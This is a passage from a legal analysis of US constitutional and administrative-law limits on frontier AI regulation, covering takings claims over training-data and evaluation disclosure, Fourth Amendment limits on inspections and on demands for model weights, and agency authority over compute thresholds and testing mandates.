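After September 1978, the statute let EPA disclose all health, safety and environmental data, though it still protected manufacturing processes. Monsanto knew this when it submitted later studies, and it received permission to sell its pesticides in return. The Court said Monsanto could sell only abroad if it valued the secrets more than the American market. Monsanto therefore had no takings claim for these later studies.

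The protection depended on when Monsanto submitted a study, not on when it did the research. It would have lost the protection for a study finished in 1975 but submitted in 1979.

### Weighing and automatic takings

The Court analyzed Monsanto's claim under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). New York's landmarks law had stopped the owner of Grand Central Terminal from building an office tower on top of it. In such cases a court weighs three factors:

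1. the economic impact of the regulation on the owner;
2. how far it interferes with the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations;
3. the character of the government's action, such as whether it resembles a physical invasion or adjusts "the benefits and burdens of economic life" for the common good.

The terminal's owner lost, partly because it could still run the terminal as before. Most owners lose under this test. In *MHC Financing v. City of San Rafael* (2013), a dispute about rent control at a mobile home park, the Ninth Circuit thought that even an 81 percent loss of value would not have been enough.

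Some government actions are "per se" takings, which require compensation without courts weighing other factors. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that physically appropriating personal property is a taking, like appropriating land. The case concerned a federal program to support raisin prices, which one year required growers to set aside 47 percent of their crop for the government. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had appropriated growers' right to exclude people from their land by giving union organizers access to farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a regulation that removes all economic value from land is normally a taking.

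Developers want one of these rules to cover trade secrets. xAI says that AB 2013 appropriates its right to exclude others from confidential information, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The argument has some force because a trade secret is worth little once its owner can't exclude anyone, whereas a farmer still has a farm after organizers visit for three hours.

Courts have three reasons to hesitate before treating every compelled disclosure of a valuable secret as automatically a taking. The Supreme Court used the *Penn Central* factors in *Monsanto*, which is still good law. Information also differs from raisins because its owner can keep using it after publication. The most practical reason is that the law already makes businesses disclose much that they would rather not reveal, including ingredients and accident records. If all such disclosures of valuable secrets were takings,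 the government might have to pay for ordinary consumer protection.

### Cigarette recipes and drug prices

In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to submit the ingredients of each brand and let officials publish the lists if they concluded that this "could reduce risks to public health". The state had argued that, as in *Monsanto*, the companies received a valuable benefit in return, the right to sell tobacco in Massachusetts. The court replied that permission to sell a legal product is not a benefit that a state can exchange for constitutional rights.

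*Reilly* is less useful to developers than this suggests. The two judges in the majority disagreed about why the companies should win, as Musser explains. One thought publication was a per se taking because it completely destroyed the property. The other would have limited the per se rule to land but found a taking under *Penn Central*. Three years later, in *Pharmaceutical Care Management Association v. Rowe*, the same court upheld a Maine law that required companies that manage drug benefits to disclose confidential business information to their clients. According to the controlling opinion, firms in such a heavily regulated industry should have expected such a requirement.

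The Ninth Circuit rejected a takings claim in *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), the Oregon drug-price case in which it also rejected a free speech claim. Oregon may publish a trade secret from a manufacturer's report if the public interest requires it. By the end of 2023, manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, and the state had published none of them. PhRMA challenged the law on its face, so it had to show that every possible publication would be a taking.

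The Ninth Circuit declined to treat publication as a per se taking and found that none of the *Penn Central* factors helped PhRMA. It reasoned that drug makers should expect disclosure rules because governments have regulated their industry for more than a century, and Oregon's trade secret law had allowed disclosures in the public interest since 1987. The judges considered the disclosure law equivalent to the pesticide statute after 1978 because companies now file their reports knowing that Oregon may publish them. On economic impact, they reasoned that Oregon might publish only part of a secret compilation of data, which could leave most of its value intact. They also found that the law adjusted economic burdens for the common good and did not invade anyone's property. Judge Carlos Bea dissented on speech but agreed that the takings claim failed, because Oregon's public-interest exception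 was so old.

The decision conflicts with *Reilly* on whether market access is a benefit that can justify the loss of a trade secret. *Horne* seems to support the tobacco companies, because the Supreme Court refused to treat the right to sell raisins as a government benefit. But the Court distinguished *Monsanto* by explaining that "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." A state defending an AI law would argue that a model capable of helping to make a nerve agent is more like the pesticide. That comparison works well for a safety assessment but poorly for a list of training data unrelated to the danger.

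PhRMA's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* to the Supreme Court overstates the holding in *Stolfi* by presenting it as a rule that companies in "highly regulated" industries can never have a takings claim over trade secrets. The Ninth Circuit said that expectations would vary with the secret and the reason for publishing it. A manufacturer could still sue if Oregon published its production formula. But the comparison with the period after 1978 goes nearly as far as PhRMA fears, because on that reasoning a state can defeat most expectations of secrecy by announcing its disclosure rule in advance. The property law blog Inverse Condemnation calls this a "bootstrap rationale" that uses regulation to justify more regulation.

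In June 2026 the Court asked the federal government for its views before deciding whether to take the case. A 2009 study by David Thompson and Melanie Wachtell found that the Court eventually takes about a third of such cases. A lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which opposes Oregon's law, quotes an estimate of 70 to 75 percent (Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge*), which looks too high.

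xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) warns the justices that *Stolfi* exposes training data and even Coca-Cola's formula to forced disclosure. The company could also distinguish *Stolfi*, because few laws regulated AI developers when xAI began building its datasets in 2023. A court could reasonably find that drug makers expected such a law and AI companies did not. This argument will get weaker as states pass more AI laws.

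### xAI's missing evidence

AB 2013 is unusually vulnerable to xAI's takings claim in *X.AI LLC v. Bonta*. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out that the law has no exception for trade secrets. It also applies to models released more than two years before California adopted it. Sokhansanj thinks this retroactive reach could strengthen the claim, because a company may have built its datasets when no law required it to describe them.

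However, xAI must show that the law would make it reveal an actual secret. According to Goodwin (2026), xAI argues that it would lose trade secrets if it had to name any source more specific than the internet as a whole. Whether the law requires this depends on how much detail a "high-level summary" needs, which is also at issue in xAI's vagueness claim.

Judge Bernal found that xAI had not shown this claim was likely to succeed. According to the law firm Jones Walker, he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but called the company's pleadings "generalized" and "abstract". xAI had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors' in a way that deserved protection.

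This requirement doesn't have to ruin a company's secret, because judges routinely let parties file such evidence under seal. xAI could submit its real list of sources, the summary it thinks the statute requires, and an expert's account of what a rival could learn from that summary. It would also have to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic could comply without apparent harm. Sokhansanj expects the claim to become much weaker if California's attorney general accepts those two companies' general descriptions as sufficient.

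### One developer, two models

Suppose a state passes a disclosure law in 2026 that takes effect in 2027. For every model they offer, developers must publish their evaluation methods, including the test questions, and their data recipe, meaning the sources, proportions and filters they used. One company released a model in 2024 and will release another in 2028. It has kept both its evaluation methods and its data recipes secret.

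| | With a right to redact trade secrets | Without a right to redact |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | Probably no taking | The developer's best case, especially over the data recipe |
| 2028 model | Probably no taking | Weak claim under *Stolfi*, better under *Reilly* |

If the company has a right to redact, it can keep its secret by removing the proportions and filters from what it publishes. SB 53 gives developers this right, and also keeps trade secrets out of the public reports that the state writes from what developers submit. Sokhansanj describes these provisions as a "safety valve". The attorney general could still claim that a redacted passage wasn't secret, but a court would then have to decide only about that passage. But a developer can redact too much, and outsiders can't easily tell.

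Without a right to redact, the company would lose most of the value of its recipe. It has a good argument about the 2024 model, because it developed the recipe before any law required publication. The state could answer that the Court in *Monsanto* rejected a similar argument for data submitted before 1972, when the statute had no provision on disclosure. But Monsanto had voluntarily given its data to the government, in an industry with a long history of regulation, while the AI company had given the state nothing.

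The state could also argue that the company may withdraw the 2024 model before the law takes effect and publish nothing. That is a real choice if customers use the model through the company's website, but much less of one if the company released the weights, because it can't recall downloaded copies.

The claim over the 2028 model is weaker because the company will release it knowing the rule, as Monsanto did when it submitted studies after 1978. The company may object that the 2028 recipe is mostly the 2024 recipe with small changes. But the recipe's age will not help if a court treats releasing a model like submitting a study in *Monsanto*.

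The state also has a stronger case for publishing the evaluation methods than the recipe. The pesticide statute of 1978 opened safety data to the public but still protected manufacturing processes. Evaluation methods resemble the safety data, and the recipe resembles a manufacturing process, so *Monsanto* would largely support a law that drew the same line. The law should still let developers withhold the exact test questions, because other companies could train their models on published questions, and those models would then score well whether or not they were safe.

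### A price, not a prohibition

A developer that wins a takings claim can usually expect money, since the Constitution allows the government to take property for public use if it pays. In *Monsanto*, the trial court blocked EPA from using and disclosing the company's data. The Supreme Court reversed that part of the decision because the company could seek compensation through the statute's arbitration process and then sue the United States for anything still owed.

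*Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) made it easier to sue over a taking but left compensation as the usual remedy. A Pennsylvania township had ordered owners of land with graves to admit the public during the day. The Supreme Court allowed Rose Mary Knick, who had a small graveyard on her farm, to sue in federal court without first seeking compensation in state court. The Court added that courts have no basis to block a taking as long as the owner has an adequate way to obtain compensation afterwards.

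A state that loses could therefore keep its disclosure law and pay compensation. If the recipe was worth $100 million as a secret and $10 million after publication, the state would owe $90 million. If five developers had similar claims, it would owe $450 million. Most legislatures would rather add a right to redact. Under the pesticide statute, competitors who relied on another company's data had to pay for it. That arrangement would be hard to copy for AI, because anyone could read a recipe posted online and nobody would know which rivals had used it.

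Collecting compensation from a state is more complicated than collecting it from the federal government. Because states have immunity in federal court, the developer would normally have to sue in state court. PhRMA instead asked only for a declaration that publication without compensation would be unconstitutional. The Ninth Circuit accepted that such a ruling would be useful because it would bind Oregon in later suits for compensation.

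Courts have sometimes blocked the law anyway. The First Circuit did so in *Reilly* because Massachusetts had provided no way to compensate the tobacco companies, according to Musser. He advises legislatures to create an arbitration process so that courts would be unlikely to strike down the whole statute. In *Horne*, the government fined growers who had refused to hand over their raisins. The Supreme Court canceled the fine without making them pay first and sue later. A taking that has no public purpose is also unlawful even if the government pays compensation, though a safety law would rarely lack such a purpose.

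xAI wants an order against enforcement, not a payment. California can answer that its own constitution requires compensation for takings and that its courts are open to xAI. If judges accept that answer, xAI's takings claim will not stop AB 2013 even if the company proves that it has a genuine secret.

### Banning a model that cost a fortune

Suppose a future law bars the release of any model that fails a state's safety test. A company spends $500 million on training, and its model fails. The company will say that the state has made the model worthless.

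The per se rules would probably not help a developer. The state has not seized the weights, so the ban is unlike the raisin program. The *Lucas* rule protects land, and the Court wrote in *Lucas* that an owner of personal property should know that new regulation "might even render his property economically worthless". In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court found no taking when the government banned the sale of eagle feathers, including those that traders had acquired legally. The traders could still own the feathers and charge people to see them. The Fourth Circuit went further in *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), rejecting a takings claim against a ban on both selling and possessing devices that make guns fire faster.

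The company would probably lose under *Penn Central* too. The court would consider the value the ban destroyed, not the cost of training, and the company could still use the model internally or sell it in other states. Lawmakers in California and New York have openly debated restrictions on dangerous models since 2024, so a company that starts training now has little basis for claiming surprise. Governments have also long been able to stop harmful uses of property without compensating the owner. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court upheld Kansas's ban on alcohol even though the ban left a brewery with little value.

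The company would have a better claim if the state had approved the model and later ordered it off the market without new evidence of danger. A temporary ban could also cause unusual harm. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month halt to building near Lake Tahoe was not a per se taking, partly because land recovers its value when the halt ends, but an AI model may be obsolete by then. The economic loss would then strongly support the company's claim, though a court would still weigh it against the danger the state was trying to prevent.

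## Can the government demand access to a model or its records?

A state can check a developer's safety work without publishing the developer's secrets or banning its model. Officials can ask for test logs, inspect the company's offices, or test the model themselves. The Fourth Amendment limits all of these methods because it forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" of people's houses, papers and effects, and a company's business records count as papers. The amendment binds both state and federal officials.

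The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* explains how courts define searches and seizures. Officials conduct a search if they physically intrude on a protected place for information, or violate an expectation of privacy that society considers reasonable. They seize property if they meaningfully interfere with somebody's possession of it. Police ordinarily need a warrant based on probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. Safety inspectors usually have no particular suspicion, so the Supreme Court has developed separate rules for searches that enforce regulations, called "administrative searches".

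### Warrants for inspectors

In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a San Francisco tenant could refuse to admit housing inspectors who had no warrant. On the same day, in *See v. Seattle*, it ruled for a warehouse owner convicted of turning away a fire inspector. But the Court made inspection warrants easier to get than police warrants. A judge can approve an inspection if the agency has reasonable standards for inspecting the area as a whole, even if nothing suggests a violation in that building.

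The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rule to workplace safety in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). A federal inspector had asked to look around an Idaho plumbing and electrical business, though nobody had complained about it. Its president refused because the inspector had no warrant. The government argued that requiring warrants would deprive inspectors of the advantage of surprise. The Court answered that an inspector who is turned away can get a warrant *ex parte*, without telling the business, and return unannounced. It also noted that employees remain free to report what they see at work. A state can therefore learn a good deal from a developer's engineers without searching anything.

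Warrants are unnecessary in "closely regulated" industries, where owners should expect inspections. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), five plainclothes officers had entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his license and his record of vehicles. He had neither. They checked the identification numbers on some cars and parts and found that he had stolen property. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the search and set three conditions for inspecting such a business without a warrant:

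1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without warrants are necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The statute does the job of a warrant, by telling owners to expect inspections and by limiting their time, place and scope.

The Court kept this exception narrow in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record details about their guests and show the register to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court voted 5–4 to strike down the inspection rule because it gave owners no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty for refusing it, a safeguard called "precompliance review".

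This protection places little burden on the government. Under *Patel*, an officer can issue a subpoena, a written demand for records, on a simple form and without probable cause. A review happens only if the hotel objects, and an administrative law judge can conduct it. The city argued that hotels were closely regulated, but the Court replied that it had recognized only four such industries in 45 years: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. In *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, Little reads the decision as restricting the exception for closely regulated industries.

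### A monthly copy of Airbnb's records

*Airbnb v. City of New York* applied these rules to a recurring demand for data. To find illegal short-term rentals, New York City passed an ordinance requiring booking platforms to submit a monthly report on every short-term rental in the city, including the address, the host's name and contact details, and the fees. Federal trial judge Paul Engelmayer blocked the ordinance in January 2019, before it took effect.

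Fortune's *Airbnb Wins Preliminary Ruling Blocking NYC Demand for Data* (2019) reports that the ordinance gave platforms no neutral forum where they could object before each monthly deadline. The city answered that the lawsuit itself was a review. Engelmayer replied that a lawsuit against the ordinance as a whole could not address whether a particular month's demand was reasonable for a particular company.

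The judge also thought the demand was far too broad. In 2016 it would have covered more than 700,000 Airbnb bookings, whether or not anybody suspected the hosts of breaking the law. The city had sent Airbnb and another platform only 15 targeted subpoenas, so it had not shown that such subpoenas were inadequate. The decision is a preliminary ruling by one U.S. District Court judge, and Airbnb settled with the city in 2020 before an appeals court could review it. The ruling is still the closest precedent for a law that makes a technology company send its records to the government on a schedule.

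### Is frontier AI closely regulated?

A state that wanted to inspect AI companies without warrants could argue that they belong in the same legal category as mines and gun dealers. In *Patel*, the Court contrasted hotels with industries that pose a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare." The catastrophic risks that the frontier laws address fit that description.

The newness of AI regulation does not rule out inspections without warrants. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed such inspections of stone quarries, although federal regulation of quarries began only in 1966. The Court said it would be absurd if a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never be inspected without a warrant. New York added its junkyard inspection rule in 1979, only three years before the search of Burger's business.

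The U.S. Supreme Court treated car junkyards as a new branch of the junk trade, which New York had regulated for at least 140 years. AI has no comparable history of regulation, since governments have rarely required a license to write or sell software. The frontier AI laws are also much less detailed than mine safety law, which sets specific standards and requires underground mines to be inspected at least four times a year. SB 53 mostly requires developers to write and follow their own rules, and Akerman called the Illinois bill "intentionally modest". Such laws give developers no reason to expect inspections.

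Even an old and heavily licensed profession may not count as closely regulated. In *Zadeh v. Robinson* (2019), the Fifth Circuit held that medicine as a whole does not.

Frontier AI is therefore probably not a closely regulated industry at the end of 2026. It could become one if legislators introduced licenses, technical standards and scheduled inspections. A proposed federal bill, the GAAIA, would make developers report incidents and submit to audits overseen by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Haug Partners. That would bring the industry closer to being closely regulated, but the requirements would fall well short of the rules for mines.

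Even if a court treated AI development as a closely regulated industry, a state would still have to satisfy *Burger*'s three conditions. The second, that inspections without warrants be necessary to the regulatory scheme, would be difficult to meet. Surprise inspections have some value, because a developer with advance notice could delete logs or show inspectors a safer version of its model. But a state could also surprise a developer with an *ex parte* warrant, so a court might not accept that it needs to inspect without one.

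### Four demands on a developer

Suppose California's attorney general suspects that a developer skipped a test that its safety framework promised, and he subpoenas three months of that test's logs for one model. The subpoena is almost certainly lawful. Under *See*, a subpoena must be limited in scope, relevant in purpose and specific enough that compliance is not unreasonably burdensome. The attorney general might not even need his suspicion, because the Supreme Court said in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that an agency may investigate merely because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law.

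The developer must have time to ask a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena. In *Zadeh*, Texas officials arrived at a doctor's office with a subpoena that required him to hand over patient records immediately. The Fifth Circuit held that this violated the Fourth Amendment because he had no chance to have the subpoena reviewed first. A demand for every record about every model would also be open to challenge, even with a generous deadline.

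Incident reports under the frontier laws only slightly resemble Airbnb's monthly reports, though a developer would compare the two. The laws require a report only after a particular event, and it contains a short description, not a copy of the company's database. In *Morton Salt*, the Court upheld an order that made salt producers report how they were complying with an earlier order. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), it also rejected banks' Fourth Amendment objections to reporting large cash transactions.

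The quarterly summaries of internal-use risk are somewhat closer to the Airbnb data. But they are summaries, and they concern the developer's own conduct, whereas New York City wanted to search Airbnb's records for other people's violations. A law that required developers to hand over every user's conversations each month would be much harder to defend.

To withstand a court challenge, a reporting statute should specify what triggers a report and what the report must contain. It should also let a developer object before penalties begin. Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, so a court would hear the objection before the developer paid anything. But the developer might still owe a penalty for the period in which it refused to report. A statute could remove that risk by preventing penalties from accumulating while a judge considers a reasonable objection.

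States could also seek information from the cloud companies that rent out computing power. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that these companies report foreign customers' large training runs, including each customer's name, payment details and internet addresses. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) distinguishes usage figures such as processing power and training time, which she thinks a government may require, from customers' encrypted data. People usually lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company, but Lu argues that customers keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in data they encrypt so that the cloud company cannot read it. Her argument is persuasive because these customers give the company data to store without revealing the information in it.

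Inspectors might want to arrive unannounced to see how a company guards its model weights, or whether employees can bypass its controls. Unless the company consents, the inspectors should get a warrant. They don't need evidence of a violation if they have a neutral plan, such as inspecting every covered developer once a year in random order. The warrant should state which offices and systems they may examine. A judge can also protect secrets. In *Dewey*, the Supreme Court cited a judge's order requiring mine inspectors to keep a company's trade secrets confidential.

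State officials enforcing New York's RAISE Act could not safely rely on *New York v. Burger* (1987) to inspect without a warrant, even if federal courts decided that AI was closely regulated. New York's highest court rejected the closely regulated exception under the state's own constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992), as an editor's note to *Burger* points out.

Officials need no special power to test a model that is already on sale. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Barlow's* that an inspector may observe without a warrant whatever the public can observe, and anyone can open an account and ask a chatbot questions. Officials need legal authority to test an unreleased model, or a version without the filters that customers get.

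No court appears to have ruled on a compulsory test of this kind. An order would be most likely to survive a legal challenge if it named the model, the dangers the state wanted to test for, the testers and the dates, and let the developer object before a judge. Testers could send questions to the model while it stayed on the developer's computers. The intrusion would be moderate, and the state would learn most of what it needed.

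A demand for the weights is harder to justify. The developer would keep its own copy, so it is debatable whether copying "interferes" with its possession enough to be a seizure. But the developer would lose control over who had the model, and someone could steal it from the government. Engelmayer objected that New York's ordinance required "a wholesale replica" of a platform's local database, and a copy of the weights reproduces a developer's main asset even more completely. A judge should ask why testing on the developer's computers would not be enough.

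The state might have a good reason to demand a copy of the weights, since some tests require changing them, for instance to find out whether a criminal could remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. But testers could often run these tests at the company. If they needed a copy, the order should require secure storage, forbid other uses and set a deletion date. The developer might also claim compensation if officials disclosed its secrets.

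### When the tester is a private company

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government. A law that makes a developer test its own model therefore involves no search, because the company is examining its own property. But the state must justify demanding the results.

It is less clear whether an audit by a private company counts as a government search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railroads to test employees for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents and allowed tests in some other situations. The Court held that even the optional tests counted as government searches because the government had encouraged them and wanted to share the results. Lu similarly argues that cloud companies might become government agents if they inspect customers' data with no purpose of their own.

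A developer could argue that Illinois's auditors are government agents too, since the law requires the audit. The state could answer that the developer chooses and pays the auditor, which checks compliance under a private contract. That answer is uncertain under *Skinner*, because the railroads were also private companies.

The audit would probably be reasonable even if a court treated it as a search. It happens on a predictable schedule, covers a defined subject, and lets the developer keep sensitive documents on its premises. In *Skinner*, the Court upheld the drug tests even though it treated them as searches. The audit would be more vulnerable if the state chose the auditor and told it to look through unrelated files for crimes. Illinois could make the duty easier to defend by letting a developer take an access dispute to a judge before facing a penalty.

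### Can a company refuse to incriminate itself?

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government may not compel anyone to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that corporations do not have this privilege and cannot use it to withhold records.

Executives cannot use their own privilege to protect the company's records either. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), a grand jury ordered Randy Braswell to produce the records of two companies he wholly owned. He argued that handing them over would incriminate him by showing that the records existed and that he had them. The Court rejected this argument by five votes to four, reasoning that he held the records as the companies' representative. Prosecutors could use the records against him but could not tell the jury that he had handed them over.

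An AI company must therefore produce its evaluation logs even if they reveal a crime. An engineer who falsified them could still refuse to answer questions about what she did if the answers might help convict her. The company would then have to find someone else to explain the logs.

### Access as the price of a license or contract

A state might try to avoid some of these procedures by making access a condition of releasing a model. A firearms case, *United States v. Biswell* (1972), supports this approach. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that a dealer who accepts a federal license knows that officials will inspect his records and guns. The Court also said in *See* that it did not question licensing programs that require an inspection before a company markets a product. A safety test before each release would fit that description well, because developers would know when to expect it and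 what it covered.

But a license does not make every search lawful. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government generally cannot require people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit. The U.S. Supreme Court refused in *Barlow's* to treat running a business as consent to inspections. In *Lebron v. Secretary* (2014), the Eleventh Circuit struck down a Florida law that made welfare applicants take drug tests, even though they had to sign a consent form. Drug tests intrude on the body, so the case is not a close match for AI, but it shows that courts can reject signed consent when people have little real choice. A release condition should therefore be reasonable in its own right. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons probably would be reasonable, but requiring a company to let the government read all its email at any time would not.

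A government that buys AI services can ask for more access, because a developer can decline the contract and sell to others. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court held that a Navy contractor gave up his right to object to an inspection of his accounts when he agreed to it in the contract. The Court later vacated the judgment, but the principle is sensible if the agreement is clear and the access relates to the work. Consent is less convincing if a company fears retaliation for refusing. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questions how voluntary the federal government's pre-release review is, because the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 after the company had cooperated.

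## Can a mandate fail because the wrong body imposed it?

A court can strike down a sensible testing rule because the officials who issued it had no power to do so. Congress can regulate AI companies under its power over interstate commerce. A federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it, and the president needs authority from a statute or the Constitution to give orders to a private company. States have a general power to protect their residents, but they may not burden trade with other states too heavily, and federal law overrides conflicting state laws.

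If a developer wins because the wrong body imposed the mandate, Congress could still enact the same rule. But Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so the developer may be free of the rule for years.

### Limits on federal agencies

Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), courts accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute it administered if that interpretation was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about a fisheries agency that made herring boat owners pay for the observers who monitored their catch, though Congress had not specified who should pay in that fishery. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, though an agency's expertise may persuade them. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by letting it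 define a term or adopt "appropriate" rules. Judges then check that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned sensibly.

Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of great economic and political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act to push electricity generation from coal toward gas, wind and solar. The Court found it unlikely that Congress had granted such a power in an obscure provision, especially since Congress had repeatedly declined to enact similar programs.

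*Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) concerned the president's own powers. President Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency law that lets the president "regulate" imports. Six justices held that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them. Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues relied on the major questions doctrine, while Justice Elena Kagan and two others thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. A challenger may therefore win without the doctrine if the statute's ordinary meaning does not cover the president's action. Roberts and the two who joined him also refused to exempt emergencies and foreign affairs from the doctrine, which matters for AI because presidents tend to describe it as a matter of national security.

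Congress can also delegate too much power to an agency. The nondelegation doctrine requires it to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court voted 6–3 to uphold a law that lets the FCC charge phone companies to subsidize service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress had not set a rate, but it had stated the general policy and limited the FCC to raising what was "sufficient" to carry it out. The Court has not struck down a statute on nondelegation grounds since 1935.

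An agency that clearly has the power to act must still give good reasons for using it. The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the federal highway safety agency had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts because it doubted that the belts would do much good. The Supreme Court rejected the decision because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. This review is much stricter than the rational basis review that courts apply to statutes. The judge considers only the reasons the agency gave at the time, and the agency has to respond to important objections.

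### Setting and moving a compute threshold

Suppose Congress tells the Commerce Department to set a compute threshold above which models are likely to pose severe risks to public safety, and to review it every year. Commerce chooses 10^26 operations and later lowers the number to 10^25. The major questions doctrine would not help a challenger, because Congress plainly gave Commerce the job. A nondelegation claim would also be weak, since the Court has upheld statutes that gave agencies little more guidance than to act in the "public interest".

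The developer would do better to attack Commerce's reasons. Based on the training figures in the earlier table, the new threshold would cover GPT-4, Llama 3.1-405B and GPT-5 but not DeepSeek-V3. A developer could submit test results showing that DeepSeek-V3 performs at least as well as GPT-4, along with the research on distillation and inference. That evidence would barely help in a challenge to a statute, but Commerce would have to answer it. The department might reply that no other measure is available before training starts. If it ignored the evidence, a court could send the rule back to the department.

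But judges are cautious about second-guessing technical predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Court let nuclear regulators assume, for licensing purposes, that permanently stored waste would release no radiation. It said courts should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Commerce would probably keep its threshold if it had read the objections and explained its choice. Even if it lost, it could usually adopt the same threshold again with a better explanation.

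The result changes if Congress writes 10^26 into the statute and asks Commerce only to carry the law out. The Clean Air Act required permits for sources that emitted more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. For greenhouse gases, those thresholds would have covered a huge number of small sources, so EPA raised them to as much as 100,000 tons. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Court held that an agency cannot replace a number Congress has chosen, even to make a law workable. Commerce would likewise be unable to change 10^26, however outdated it became.

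An agency with no AI statute would be in the weakest position. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. If it relied on those words to require every frontier model to pass a safety test before release, a court would very likely see a major question, because the FTC would be using an old law to claim a new power over a huge industry after Congress had debated AI bills for years without enacting them. The FTC could much more safely punish a company that lied to customers about its test results, since the statute has always covered deception.

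State law limits what state agencies can impose, so developers may challenge any rules that New York's new AI office adds. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down smoking restrictions because a health council had made a policy choice that belonged to the legislature. The AI office has clearer authority than the council had, at least for rules on reporting and publication. A rule barring risky releases would be much harder to defend, particularly because lawmakers removed such a ban from the RAISE Act. California avoids the problem because its Department of Technology can only recommend changes.

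The way an agency punishes violations can also be unlawful. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury trial, because the charge resembled an ordinary fraud suit and the penalty was meant to punish him. A federal AI agency that fined a developer this way for misleading statements about safety would face the same objection.

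A fine for filing an incident report late looks less like a traditional lawsuit than the fraud claim in *Jarkesy* did. *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977) let an agency impose workplace safety penalties without a jury, and *Jarkesy* distinguished that case without overruling it. Congress can avoid the issue by making the agency sue in federal court. The Seventh Amendment's jury right does not apply in state courts, and penalties under the three frontier laws mostly require the state's attorney general to sue anyway.

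### A reporting duty from a Korean War statute

President Joe Biden tried to create a reporting duty without new legislation. His Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about their plans to train powerful models, their measures to protect the weights, and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10^26 operations, which the states later adopted, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct industrial production toward national defense. One section lets the president demand information needed to administer the act.

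A court might well have upheld a modest version of this duty. The act expressly mentions reports, and the government had used it for decades to survey industries that matter to the military. The government could have argued that it needed to know which companies could build advanced models and whether foreign spies could steal them. A challenger would have replied that continuing reports on bioweapons tests are safety regulation, and that Congress passed the act to get tanks and steel made. The act's wording covers a survey of chips and staff more clearly than it covers safety tests. Its power to collect information would not have supported an order to delay a dangerous model.

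No court ruled on the executive order or the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under it in September 2024. The rule would have required quarterly reports, but Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule. The next president can cancel a mandate made by executive order as quickly as it was created.

### When is voluntary testing really voluntary?

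Trump did not claim any power to compel developers in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which he signed on June 2, 2026. He told agencies to design a "voluntary framework" for testing models before release. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks of cyber capability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. Trump cited no specific statute, and he wrote that nothing in the section on the framework authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

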